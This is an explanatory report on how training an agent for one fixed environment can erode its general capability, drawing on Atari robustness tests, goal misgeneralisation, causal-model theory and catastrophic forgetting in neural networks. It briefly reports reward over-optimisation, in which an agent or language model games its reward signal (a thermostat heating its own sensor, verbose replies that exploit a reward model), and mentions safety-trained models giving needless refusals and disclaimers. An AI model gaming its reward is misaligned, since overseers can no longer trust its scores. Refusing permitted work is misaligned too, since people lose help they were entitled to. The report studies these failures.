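# Over-alignment to a fixed environment: how training for one setting can erode an agent's general capability

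## What does it mean for an agent to fit one environment too closely?

An agent is over-aligned to a fixed environment when training has fitted it so closely to one setting that it performs worse in other settings or learns them less easily. An agent here is any program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it, from a game-playing network to a language model that operates a web browser. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language-model agent in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, and its score there rose from 67.00 to 88.79. Its score in WebShop, a simulated online store, fell from 28.59 to 10.25.

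"Over-alignment" is a descriptive phrase for this, not a standard technical term, and "alignment" here means fit to an environment, not agreement with human values. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) uses "aligning" in a similar sense, for fitting a model to the text world it acts in. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses "over-alignment" differently, for the needless refusals and disclaimers that safety-trained models produce when court staff ask them to translate or summarise criminal rulings.

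Researchers mostly study this problem under other names. Overfitting, or over-specialisation, means that a model does well only on what it trained on. Catastrophic forgetting means that training on a new task sharply lowers a model's performance on earlier ones. The "alignment tax" is the general capability that a model loses when developers train it towards human preferences, and it is often called the "safety tax" when the aim is safety. These terms overlap. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats the alignment tax as a form of catastrophic forgetting.

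### The basic terms

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F, which can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The environment is everything the agent interacts with in training: the temperature reading, the switch that turns the heater on or off, the speed at which the room warms and cools, and the rule for awarding reward. The reward is the number that training tries to increase. Here it is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in a situation, and a very simple one is "heater on below 70°F, otherwise off." In the agents this report discusses, the policy is a neural network.

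A language model's environment includes details that a person would hardly count as part of the task, such as the prompt's format. Aissi and colleagues presented the same household tasks in several formats, changing the order of the information, adding tags or paraphrasing it as ordinary prose. After training on one format, two small Flan-T5 models succeeded in more than 90% of attempts with that format, up from at most 45% before training. Their success rate fell notably when the format changed, even though every format carried the same information. The researchers call this prompt overfitting.

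Two kinds of training come up throughout this subject. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random and, over many episodes, settles on the choices that earned points. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead trains a model to imitate a fixed set of example outputs. In Lambert's example, a language model that has only learned to continue web text may follow "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. After SFT on questions paired with answers, it replies that the capital is Paris.

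The base model is the model as it was before the training step being studied, and researchers measure losses against it, so which model counts as the base depends on the step. In the BabyAI experiment, the base was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already gone through instruction tuning (SFT on requests and suitable replies). Measuring the losses from instruction tuning itself would require an earlier version as the base.

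KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions P and Q over the same set of outputs, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Suppose a base model turns left or right with probability 0.5 each, and the trained model turns left with probability 0.9. With the trained model as P and the base as Q, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the two policies were identical. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.51, so KL divergence is not a true distance, though practitioners often call it one. Many RL methods subtract a multiple of it from the reward to discourage the policy from drifting far from its starting point. KL divergence includes both useful and harmful changes, so a large value is a reason to test a model more widely but is not itself evidence of damage.

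### Five different outcomes

A poor score in an unfamiliar setting can come about in several ways, and the remedies differ.

In the mildest case, the agent learns the training setting but neither gains nor loses ability elsewhere. Its score rises in the training setting and stays at the base model's level outside it. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports a clear example in small language models trained by RL to answer questions about what characters in a story or conversation believe. Accuracy on training data sets such as FANToM and HiToM rose by more than 40 to 60 percentage points. On OpenToM, which was kept out of training, the trained models performed no differently from the untuned ones. Even within FANToM, a model with over 90% accuracy on yes-or-no questions about false beliefs made no meaningful progress on questions about the same conversations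 that asked for a list. An agent that starts from a random network, as many game-playing agents do, has no earlier skills to lose, so if it fails in a changed game, the natural first explanation is that it never acquired broader skills.

A skill is overwritten when training changes the network's weights so that the model can no longer do something the base model could. A score below the base model's is necessary evidence of this, but not sufficient. The score should also stay low when testers reword the task or supply worked examples, and relearning the skill should take about as much training as learning it originally did. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) that shows why the extra evidence matters. They used SFT to train a model to follow walking directions through city streets using absolute directions, such as north and east, and then tested it with relative ones,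 such as left and right. Per-step accuracy on the relative version fell from 80.8% before training to 1.3% after it. Lambert concludes that SFT destroyed the model's spatial reasoning. It may have, but a model that could still work out the route would also score close to zero if it kept answering "north" where the test required "left".

Alternatively, the agent may still have a skill, but habits instilled by training keep it from showing under the test's conditions. The sign of this is that the skill returns easily with a different prompt, a few examples or very brief further training. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, describe models specialised for programming that may answer a question about a US president and then continue into code, often with the answer embedded in it, which makes the reply hard for a grader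 to find. Showing the model a few examples of the expected format reduces the problem. In a table of scores, part of this problem would have looked like lost knowledge.

Training can also narrow an agent's range of solutions while raising its ordinary score. To detect this, researchers let the model attempt each problem many times and compute pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts solves a problem. As an invented example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems with probability 0.3 per attempt. Its pass@1 is 0.30, and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, about 0.97. After training, the model solves one problem with probability 0.9 and never solves the other, so its pass@1 rises to 0.45 but its pass@10 falls to 0.50. A higher score on a single attempt combined with a lower score on many is the sign of narrowing. Xi and colleagues, describing earlier research, note findings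 that RL can reduce the coverage of a model's behaviour in this way.

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn, and it can occur even when the network retains everything it knew. Tests of present skills therefore cannot reveal it. Experimenters instead give the long-trained network and a fresh one the same new task and the same amount of training. If the long-trained network has lost plasticity, it progresses more slowly or reaches a lower final score. Kim and colleagues use "plasticity" differently, to mean how well a model takes up the human preferences it is currently being taught.

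One training run can produce several of these outcomes at once. It might overwrite one of the agent's skills, leave the agent unable to express another, and narrow the range of a third, so a single overall score seldom shows which outcomes occurred.

### Measuring what training has eroded

The basic method is to test the same model on many settings before and after training, and to subtract. Settings that were part of the training are held-in, and the rest are held-out. If s(e) is the score in setting e, the change is

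$$\Delta(e)=s_{\text{after}}(e)-s_{\text{base}}(e),$$

and researchers then average it separately over the held-in and the held-out settings. Xi and colleagues did this with five environments, training an agent in one and testing it in all five. They averaged eight attempts at each task to reduce the effect of chance.

Suppose a developer trains an agent in a simulated warehouse and also tests it in a kitchen and an office.

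| Setting | Base score | Score after training | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Warehouse (held-in) | 40 | 85 | +45 |
| Kitchen (held-out) | 35 | 43 | +8 |
| Office (held-out) | 50 | 38 | −12 |

Training improved the agent in the kitchen, but by less than in the warehouse, so the gap between the two settings grew from 5 points to 42. The agent lost capability only in the office, where it scores lower than it did before training. A report that gave only the scores after training, 43 in the kitchen and 38 in the office, would hide the fact that training helped in the kitchen and did harm in the office.

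The meaning of a claim of damage also depends on the comparison. A developer might fairly complain that spreading the same computing budget over all three settings would have produced a better kitchen agent. That complaint is about a missed opportunity, and testing it requires comparing the agent with a second one trained on the mixture, rather than with the base model.

Averages can also hide a loss in one setting. The mean held-out change in the table is −2, but the kitchen score rose by 8 and the office score fell by 12. Kim and colleagues define forgetting as the mean benchmark score before training minus the mean after it, which gives a loss of 2 points for these two settings. If the kitchen score had risen by 20 instead, the same formula would have given a net gain of 4 points, even though the office score would still have fallen by 12.

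Harmon and colleagues object to averaging even within a single benchmark, because remembering one fact does not make up for forgetting another. They compare the model's answers to each question before and after training and sort the questions into four groups: right both times, right then wrong, wrong then right, and wrong both times. A model can change a good deal while its average stays the same. For example, it could score 80 out of 100 both before and after training even though 12 answers had gone from right to wrong and 12 others from wrong to right.

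Some of those changes will be luck, since multiple-choice tests reward guessing. Two sets of random guesses on two-option questions would show a quarter of all items passing from right to wrong, with no knowledge involved at all. The correction that Harmon and colleagues propose assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. With accuracy a written as a fraction, the share of items that chance alone should turn from right to wrong is

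$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}).$$

For the imagined test with four options, this is (0.2/3) × 0.2, or about 1.3 questions in 100. Subtracting it from 12 leaves roughly 10.7 that guessing does not explain. The assumptions are crude, because a model that half remembers a subject does not guess evenly among the options. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that the correction also does not separate overwritten skills from unexpressed ones. A model may start getting a question wrong because the test no longer draws out knowledge it still has.

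The test conditions also have to stay constant. If the prompt, the time limit or the scaffold (the program that gives a language model tools and runs it in a loop) changes between the two measurements, the difference in scores combines the effects of training and the new conditions.

### Reward over-optimisation is a separate failure

Over-alignment is easy to confuse with reward over-optimisation, in which the score rises while the quality it is supposed to represent falls. Over-optimisation can happen even within the training environment. Suppose the thermostat's reward depends on a sensor, and the agent can switch on a lamp beside it. The agent can then earn full reward in a cold room by using the lamp to warm the sensor. An over-aligned thermostat does keep its training room at 70°F, but it fails in a house where the heater responds more slowly.

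In language models, the problem arises most often in RL from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Its output becomes the reward. Lambert writes that the reward typically keeps rising during training, while the quality of the answers improves for a time and then declines. The model may learn to write long, confident replies that score well but are unhelpful, or to repeat rare words that happen to raise the reward model's output. Lambert distinguishes this over-optimisation, in which the reward is an imperfect measure of quality, from overfitting, in which the training and test scores measure the same task on different data.

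Researchers can test for over-alignment by applying the same measure of quality in a different setting. To test for over-optimisation, they can stay in the same setting and add a second measure, such as human judges or another reward model. Bai and colleagues used a second reward model in a 2022 experiment that Lambert reproduces. They split their preference data in half, built a reward model from each half and trained a language model against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other.

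Over-optimization and over-alignment can occur in the same training run, and a penalty on KL divergence can limit both, which may be why writers do not always distinguish them. In a chapter on such penalties, Lambert himself uses "over-optimization" to describe a model that has learned so much from its reward that it performs worse outside the training distribution. If the model still answers well in the training setting, that is over-alignment.

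## Why do game-playing agents fail when a familiar game changes?

Video games provide some of the clearest examples of over-alignment, because researchers can train an agent in one version of a game, change a single detail and retest it without further training. Agents that outscore human experts in the original game often do little better than random play after the change.

Game-playing agents can fail when a familiar game changes because training rewards their actions, regardless of what information the network used to choose them. Suppose that one cue on the screen is the real reason an action works, and that a second cue accompanies it in every training situation. A policy that relies on the second cue takes the same actions, and earns the same reward, as one that relies on the first. Researchers call relying on the second cue a shortcut. It fails only when one cue appears without the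 other, which never happens in the fixed environment. Which policy the network learns therefore depends on something other than reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, name two influences: the network's inductive biases, or the kinds of solution its design and training favour, and chance effects such as its random starting weights.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

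In Pong, a table-tennis game, each player moves a paddle up and down one side of the screen to return a ball. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports a correlation above 99% between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent can therefore put its paddle in the right place by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

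They discovered this shortcut with SCoBots, agents whose decisions a person can read. A SCoBot receives a list of the objects on the screen, works out relations between them, such as distances, and uses those relations to choose an action. After training, the researchers convert the part that chooses actions into a decision tree, a series of simple tests on the relations. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers suggest this happened because the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the opponent's paddle a more reliable signal.

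To check the explanation, Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent but left it playing as before. The ball's movement did not change, so an agent that followed the ball should have been unaffected. Both the SCoBots and ordinary agents that read the screen's pixels fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's choice, had not revealed this weakness. They marked the ball and both paddles, as expected, but they do not show how the network uses each object. When the researchers removed the opponent from the SCoBots' inputs, the new agents could play both the normal game and the version with the hidden opponent. The ball was therefore a sufficient guide, but the normal game gave agents no extra reward for using it.

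### The HackAtari experiments

Researchers had documented the general problem before anyone found the Pong shortcut. In 2018, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling showed that agents trained with DQN, the first deep RL method to succeed across many Atari games, could not cope with more complex versions of the games they had learned. Cobbe and colleagues introduced CoinRun (2019) and Procgen (2020), which generate game levels automatically so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. However, a low score on a harder game is ambiguous, because even an agent that understood the original may find the new version too difficult.

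In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this ambiguity by making the games easier, or at least no harder, for people. Their software, HackAtari, changes values in an Atari game's memory while the game runs. It can recolour objects, stop the cars that a chicken has to dodge in Freeway, or hold Pong's opponent still while the ball approaches the agent.

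The researchers tested six pixel-based algorithms: DQN, three of its descendants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), and two methods that train a policy directly, PPO and IMPALA. They also tested several object-centric agents, including SCoBots. These agents receive information about objects instead of the screen image. Most agents had trained for 200 million frames of the original game, about 39 days of play at 60 frames a second, but some object-centric agents had trained for only 40 million. The main comparison covers 17 games and 32 variations, one to four per game. One sentence in the paper gives 30 variations, but the appendix lists 32. C51 agents were available for only 12 of the games.

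For the human comparison, the researchers chose 15 of the games and one variation of each. They recruited participants online and analysed data from 128 of the 160 people who completed the study. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played its variation for 15 minutes.

Raw scores are hard to compare across games, so Blüml and colleagues also calculate a relative change that takes account of random play. If M is a player's score and R is the score from random actions, the performance change is

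$$\mathrm{PC}=\frac{(M_{\text{modified}}-R_{\text{modified}})-(M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}}|}.$$

Pong scores range from −21 to 21, and random play earns about −20.6 in both versions. PPO scored 18 in the original, 38.6 points above random play, and −15 against the opponent that stands still, 5.6 points above random play. Its performance change is (5.6 − 38.6)/38.6, or about −85%. IMPALA's score fell from 9 to 6, a change of about −10% by the same calculation.

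The following table gives scores in seven of the games for two of the algorithms and for the human participants. The agents' scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People | Random play after the change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 | −21 |
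| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 | 1 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 | 1 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 | 126 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 | 202 |
| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stay still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 | 8 |
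| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 | 0 |

Across all the variations, every algorithm's average fell substantially. Human scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, and by a large margin in 11 of them. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers suggest that the Ms. Pac-Man participants were tired, or that they too had learned routes suited only to the original maze. By the formula above, these participants' performance fell by about 37%, compared with about 98% for PPO.

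### Exceptions and doubts

Some changes did not lower the agents' scores. When all the blocks in Breakout were red but the paddle and ball kept their colours, PPO scored 413, slightly more than in the original. In StarGunner, a shooting game, IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000 when the flying enemies stopped moving.

IMPALA's average stayed above the level of expert human players on the modified games, but its performance fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games used in the human study. Its original scores in some games were so far above the human level that they could fall a great deal and remain above it. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting and correcting its training data may have helped it cope with the changes, as may its smoother policy updates. Its larger network is another possible cause. Comparing IMPALA with PPO does not show whether the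 network mattered, because the paper describes PPO's network in one place as the standard design and in another as modelled on IMPALA's.

SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Object-centric agents in general coped well with new colours, as expected from the information they receive, but did badly after most changes to the gameplay. The Pong experiments help explain why, because they show that a SCoBot given the ball's exact position can still learn to rely on the opponent's paddle.

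The design of the comparison with people weakens any claim about how much better they adapt in general. The researchers deliberately picked variations on which most agents did worse and on which they expected people to do at least as well as before, so the 15 games are not a fair sample of all possible changes. The participants were beginners with plenty of room to improve, and they always played the variation last, after about half an hour of practice. However, these limitations do not explain why changing the colour of a paddle and ball reduces an expert Breakout agent's score by 99%.

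Kangaroo is a weaker example than its scores suggest, because the failure has as much to do with a poorly chosen reward as with a narrow environment. The player is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue a baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys earns more points in total than completing the rescue. Agents therefore tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. Without the monkeys, they lose their source of points and score zero.

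In a follow-up, *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run much faster and be easier to modify. They trained PPO agents on 15 of these games and tested them on altered versions. Performance again fell overall, with only rare improvements. They also write that policies do not transfer directly between independently built simulators of the same game, because small implementation differences are enough to break them. Several of the researchers also worked on HackAtari, so the new results extend the earlier ones but do not independently confirm them.

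### What an agent must learn in order to cope with change

The Pong agent had learned that the ball and the paddle move together, but its policy did not reflect which one mattered. Richens and Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent cannot adapt well to a wide enough range of changes without this kind of causal knowledge.

A causal model describes which variables influence which, and gives the probability of each variable's values for every combination of its direct causes' values. With this model, one can predict the effect of an intervention, an outside change such as holding the opponent's paddle at one height. The theorem concerns local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on any other variable, for example by setting it to a constant or adding 3 to it. A mixture of interventions applies one of several at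 random, with set probabilities.

An agent's regret is the amount of expected utility it gives up by not using the best policy. If U is utility, π the agent's policy and π* the best one, the regret is

$$\delta=\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U].$$

Suppose that an agent is told which change has occurred and keeps its regret at or below δ for every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables. Richens and Everitt show that one can then reconstruct, from the agent's policies alone, an approximate causal model of everything that influences utility. Each probability P′ in the reconstructed model satisfies

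$$|P'(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)-P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)|\le\gamma(\delta),$$

where v_i is a value of one variable, pa_i stands for the values of its direct causes, and P is the true probability. The error limit γ(δ) is zero when the agent is optimal and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. With some regret, the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. The converse also holds: an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret under these changes.

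The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's best decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on whether a hidden light is on, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The light is normally on with probability p, which is greater than 1/2 but otherwise unknown to the experimenter. The experimenter leaves the light alone with probability q and otherwise forces it off, so the light is on with probability qp. The best bet changes from "off" to "on" when qp passes 1/2. If an optimal agent switches at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.8, so the experimenter can learn p from the agent's choices. An agent with some regret might switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate of p less exact. The full proof applies this idea to interventions on several variables to recover how they influence one another.

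The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its utility.
- The best policy is not the same for every possible distribution of the environment's variables.
- The model includes every common cause of its variables, and the utility function is known.
- The result holds for almost all environments, leaving out finely tuned ones in which a variable influences the outcome but never changes its expected utility.

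It also uses "learned" to mean only that the agent's policies contain the same information as a causal model. The agent's network need not contain anything that looks like a causal diagram.

Success in one fixed environment implies much less, because it shows low regret under only one distribution. Richens and Everitt give the example of a system that has learned exactly how often each combination of two variables, X and Y, occurs. Without further assumptions, those frequencies do not show whether X causes Y or Y causes X, since either could produce the same data. Similarly, watching the ball and paddle move together in Pong does not show which follows the other. Holding the paddle still while the ball keeps moving would show this, but this never happens in the normal game.

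An agent whose policies do not contain an approximate causal model must therefore exceed the regret limit under at least one of the changes. The theorem does not identify which one, so no one could have used it to predict that hiding the opponent would defeat a Pong agent. It also does not strictly apply to Atari games, because it assumes that the agent's moves do not affect what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to tasks where they do, because this assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, but they do not prove that it does. The theorem also requires a far wider range of changes than HackAtari offers. Playing well with a red paddle does not show that a person could handle every possible intervention, and an agent could pass a modest set of tests with an incomplete causal model.

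### When the skill survives but the goal is wrong

An agent that scores badly in a changed game may be unable to play it, or it may be playing competently towards the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues call the second case goal misgeneralisation. The agent has the abilities to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour there fits a different goal that also led to good results in training. They count an agent as having an ability if a little extra training or a better prompt would bring it out faster than teaching the task from scratch. Their definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

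In the game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the far right in training, reaching the coin and running to the right-hand end earn the same reward. Suppose the agent learns the second goal, and a tester then moves the coin to the middle of the level. The agent may clear every obstacle and run straight past the coin. It can still run and jump well, but it is pursuing the wrong goal. Training on many different levels does not remove the problem if the coin is at the far right in all of them.

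Shah and colleagues describe an agent that failed in both ways. It had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world in an order that it did not know at the start. In training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order. In a case of goal misgeneralisation, the agent kept following the new partner skilfully around obstacles, even though it lost points and could observe the losses. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, its skill failed and it got stuck near the edge of the map. Following the wrong partner lost more points, since an agent that does nothing usually scores about zero and this one scored well below that.

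More varied training can help. In another of their experiments, an agent earned reward by collecting apples and could also pick up shields, which destroy the monsters that chase it. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the game without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

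Training in more environments does not always help an agent handle new ones, though. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests of Director, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains on events that this model predicts. Director performed poorly in new environments, and increasing the number of training environments did little to change that. According to the thesis, the likely reason is that Director's learned model did not carry over to the new environments.

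The Atari scores alone cannot establish whether an agent learned the wrong goal or lacks the skill to play the changed game, though Blüml and colleagues treat poor performance on easier games as evidence of wrong goals. A Breakout agent that scores 4 when its paddle and ball turn red may no longer recognise them, which would be a failure of skill. The Pong agent is closer to goal misgeneralisation, because it seems to follow the opponent's paddle competently. To tell the two failures apart under the definition from Shah and colleagues, researchers would need to measure how quickly each agent learns to play the changed game, compared with an untrained one.

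### What these agents had to lose

The Atari agents began with random networks, so most of their failures occurred because they had never acquired broad capabilities. The human participants already had years of experience with moving objects and could recognise a ball whatever its colour.

Training can still leave such an agent scoring lower than random play. In a recoloured version of River Raid, a flying game, random actions scored about 1,476 points, while PPO scored 368 and IMPALA 721. These low scores are more likely to come from habits that worked with the original colours but lowered scores with the new ones than from forgotten skills, since random play requires no skill.

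Blüml and colleagues tested agents after training, so their results do not show whether performance on the variations rose early in training and declined later, which would be evidence that an agent had gained some breadth and then lost it. Their tests also do not measure the ability to learn, which can decline separately when an agent overfits its earliest experience, an effect called primacy bias. Direct evidence that training erases skills has to come from networks that already had other skills when the training began.

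## Why does learning a new task erase old skills?

Learning a new task can erase an old skill because a neural network uses the same weights for both, and training on the new task alone does nothing to preserve the old answers. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on 17 "ones" sums, such as 4 + 1 and 1 + 7, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on 17 "twos" sums, such as 2 + 5 and 7 + 2. According to French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth.

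People forget more gradually than neural networks do. In an experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to answer a nonsense syllable such as "dax" with an adjective, and then learned a different adjective for the same syllable. Their memory of the old pairs faded slowly. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it lost the old pairs almost completely. The network learned both lists without trouble when trained on them together, so the forgetting came from the order of training.

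### An example with two weights

A model with two weights is enough to show the cause. Its output for an input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its weights start at (1, 1). The old task is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), which the model already does. The new task is to output 3 for the input (1, 0), but the model currently outputs 1.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The loss is a measure of error, here half the squared difference between the output and the target. Each step changes the weights by

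$$\Delta w=\eta\,(t-y)\,x_{\text{new}},$$

where x_new is the new input, t its target, y the current output and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The second number in the new input is 0, so w₂ never changes. Training raises w₁ until the weights reach (3, 1) and the model outputs 3, as required. The output for the old input is now 3 + 1 = 4, when it should be 2.

The model could have done both tasks. With weights (3, −1), it would output 3 − 1 = 2 for the old input and 3 for the new one. Training did not find these weights because no error on the new task would lower w₂. If the old example had stayed in the training data, its output would have risen above 2 as w₁ grew, and correcting that error would have lowered w₂. Training on both examples together ends at (3, −1).

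Whether a new task disturbs an old one depends on how much their inputs overlap. Each training step changes the old output by

$$\Delta y_{\text{old}}=\eta\,(t-y)\,(x_{\text{old}}\cdot x_{\text{new}}).$$

The last factor multiplies the two inputs component by component and adds the results. For (1, 1) and (1, 0), it is 1. If the new input is instead (1, −1), with target 2, the factor is 1 − 1 = 0, so the inputs are orthogonal. Training then changes the weights from (1, 1) to (2, 0), which raises the new output to 2 and leaves the old output at 2, so the model forgets nothing.

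Overlap can also help. If the correct answer for the old input had been 4, and the model had not yet learned it, training on the new task alone would have taught it the right answer. French points out that the shared weights that cause catastrophic forgetting in real networks also let them generalise to inputs they were not trained on.

Early remedies therefore had drawbacks. French's own method, activation sharpening, slightly raised the activity of a network's most active internal units for each input and lowered the activity of the rest. Different inputs then relied on different units, and the network forgot much less, as long as it did not have too many patterns to learn. However, networks with such sparse internal codes generalised less well to new examples.

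### How much damage an update does

The same reasoning extends to networks with billions of weights. Let L be the loss on the old task, w* the weights at which training on that task ended, and Δ the total change that the new training makes to them. For a small change, the old loss becomes approximately

$$L(w^*+\Delta)\approx L(w^*)+\nabla L(w^*)^{\top}\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta.$$

Here ∇L is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. H is a matrix of second derivatives that describes the loss's curvature, or how quickly its slope changes in each direction. If w* is an optimum for the old task, the slope there is zero and the middle term disappears. The damage is then about

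$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta,$$

which is half the squared weight change, weighted by the old loss's curvature.

In the two-weight example, the change from (1, 1) to (3, 1) is Δ = (2, 0), and all four entries of H are 1. The formula gives ½ × 2² = 2. Calculating the loss directly also gives 2, since the old output is wrong by 2 and the loss is half the squared error. The two results match exactly because the loss in this example is quadratic in the weights.

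Doubling a change in the same direction quadruples the damage, but direction matters as much as size. Moving from (1, 1) to (3, −1) does no damage because the old loss has no curvature in that direction, even though the move is longer than the one to (3, 1), at about 2.8 against 2. Elastic weight consolidation, a method for reducing forgetting, uses this fact by estimating which weights matter most to the old task and penalising changes to them.

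The formula is less reliable for large changes. French describes "weight cliffs", places where moving the weights even a short distance radically disrupts earlier learning. Also, if the network has not reached an optimum for a skill, the slope is not zero, and a small update can improve or harm the skill. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares the direction of each update on a new task with the gradient of the loss on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images, to see whether the update would raise that loss. It concludes that forgetting came from updates that caused larger shifts in the network's output distribution on the new task.

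Some models can still forget because they lack room. If the two-weight model also had to output 2 for the input (0, 1), w₂ would have to be 2, but the other two tasks already require it to be −1, so no training method could satisfy all three. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) presents evidence of a similar limit in small language models trained on very large data sets. Such a model may be so close to full that it cannot learn new information without overwriting some of what it already knows, which sets a minimum on how much it forgets.

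### Damage from an untrained output layer

Developers often adapt an image-recognition network by replacing its last layer, called the head, with a new one for the new labels. The head makes its predictions from features, which the lower layers compute. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed that starting with an untrained head can spoil good features. While the head is still wrong, gradient descent reduces the error partly by changing the lower layers. This changes the features of inputs like those in the training data but largely preserves those of very different inputs. The head then adjusts to the changed features and fits the unchanged ones poorly.

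A toy example shows the effect. Suppose the correct output is always x₁ + x₂, and the model computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where v is the head. Earlier training has set the features to their ideal values, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so setting v to 1 would solve the task for every input. The head starts at 0, and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with target 1.

If a developer trains only the head, v rises to 1 and the model is correct everywhere. If the developer trains all the weights together in very small steps, v and b₁ both rise until their product reaches 1, with v at about 0.79 and b₁ at about 1.27. b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is 0 in the training example. The model therefore outputs about 0.79 instead of 1 for the unfamiliar input (0, 1), although it fits the training example perfectly.

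Kumar and colleagues compared the two methods on ten image data sets. On images like those in the training data, training every layer gave an average accuracy of 85%, and training only the head gave 83%. On images from a different distribution, such as sketches of objects the network had learned from photographs, training every layer gave 59% and training only the head gave 66%. The seven-point gap is a difference between the two methods, not a drop from the network's earlier score.

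Training every layer did better on unfamiliar images than training only the head when the original features were poor or when the two sets of images were very similar. Stopping training early did not solve the problem. Training the head first and then every layer worked better, raising accuracy on the unfamiliar images by 10 points over training every layer from the start. In the invented example, the head would already be at 1 when full training began, so no error would be left to distort the features.

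Developers normally keep a language model's existing output layer when they fine-tune it to write text. This kind of distortion is therefore a greater concern when they give the model a new head, as they often do to turn it into a classifier or a reward model.

### What fine-tuned language models lose

Fine-tuning can make language models forget a lot, although there was some reason to hope that their earlier training would prevent catastrophic forgetting. French describes work by McRae and Hetherington in which networks first trained on random samples from a highly structured domain did not forget catastrophically when they learned new examples. The networks had already picked up the domain's regularities, so the new examples resembled what they had learned. Language is also highly structured, and language models train on enormous samples of it.

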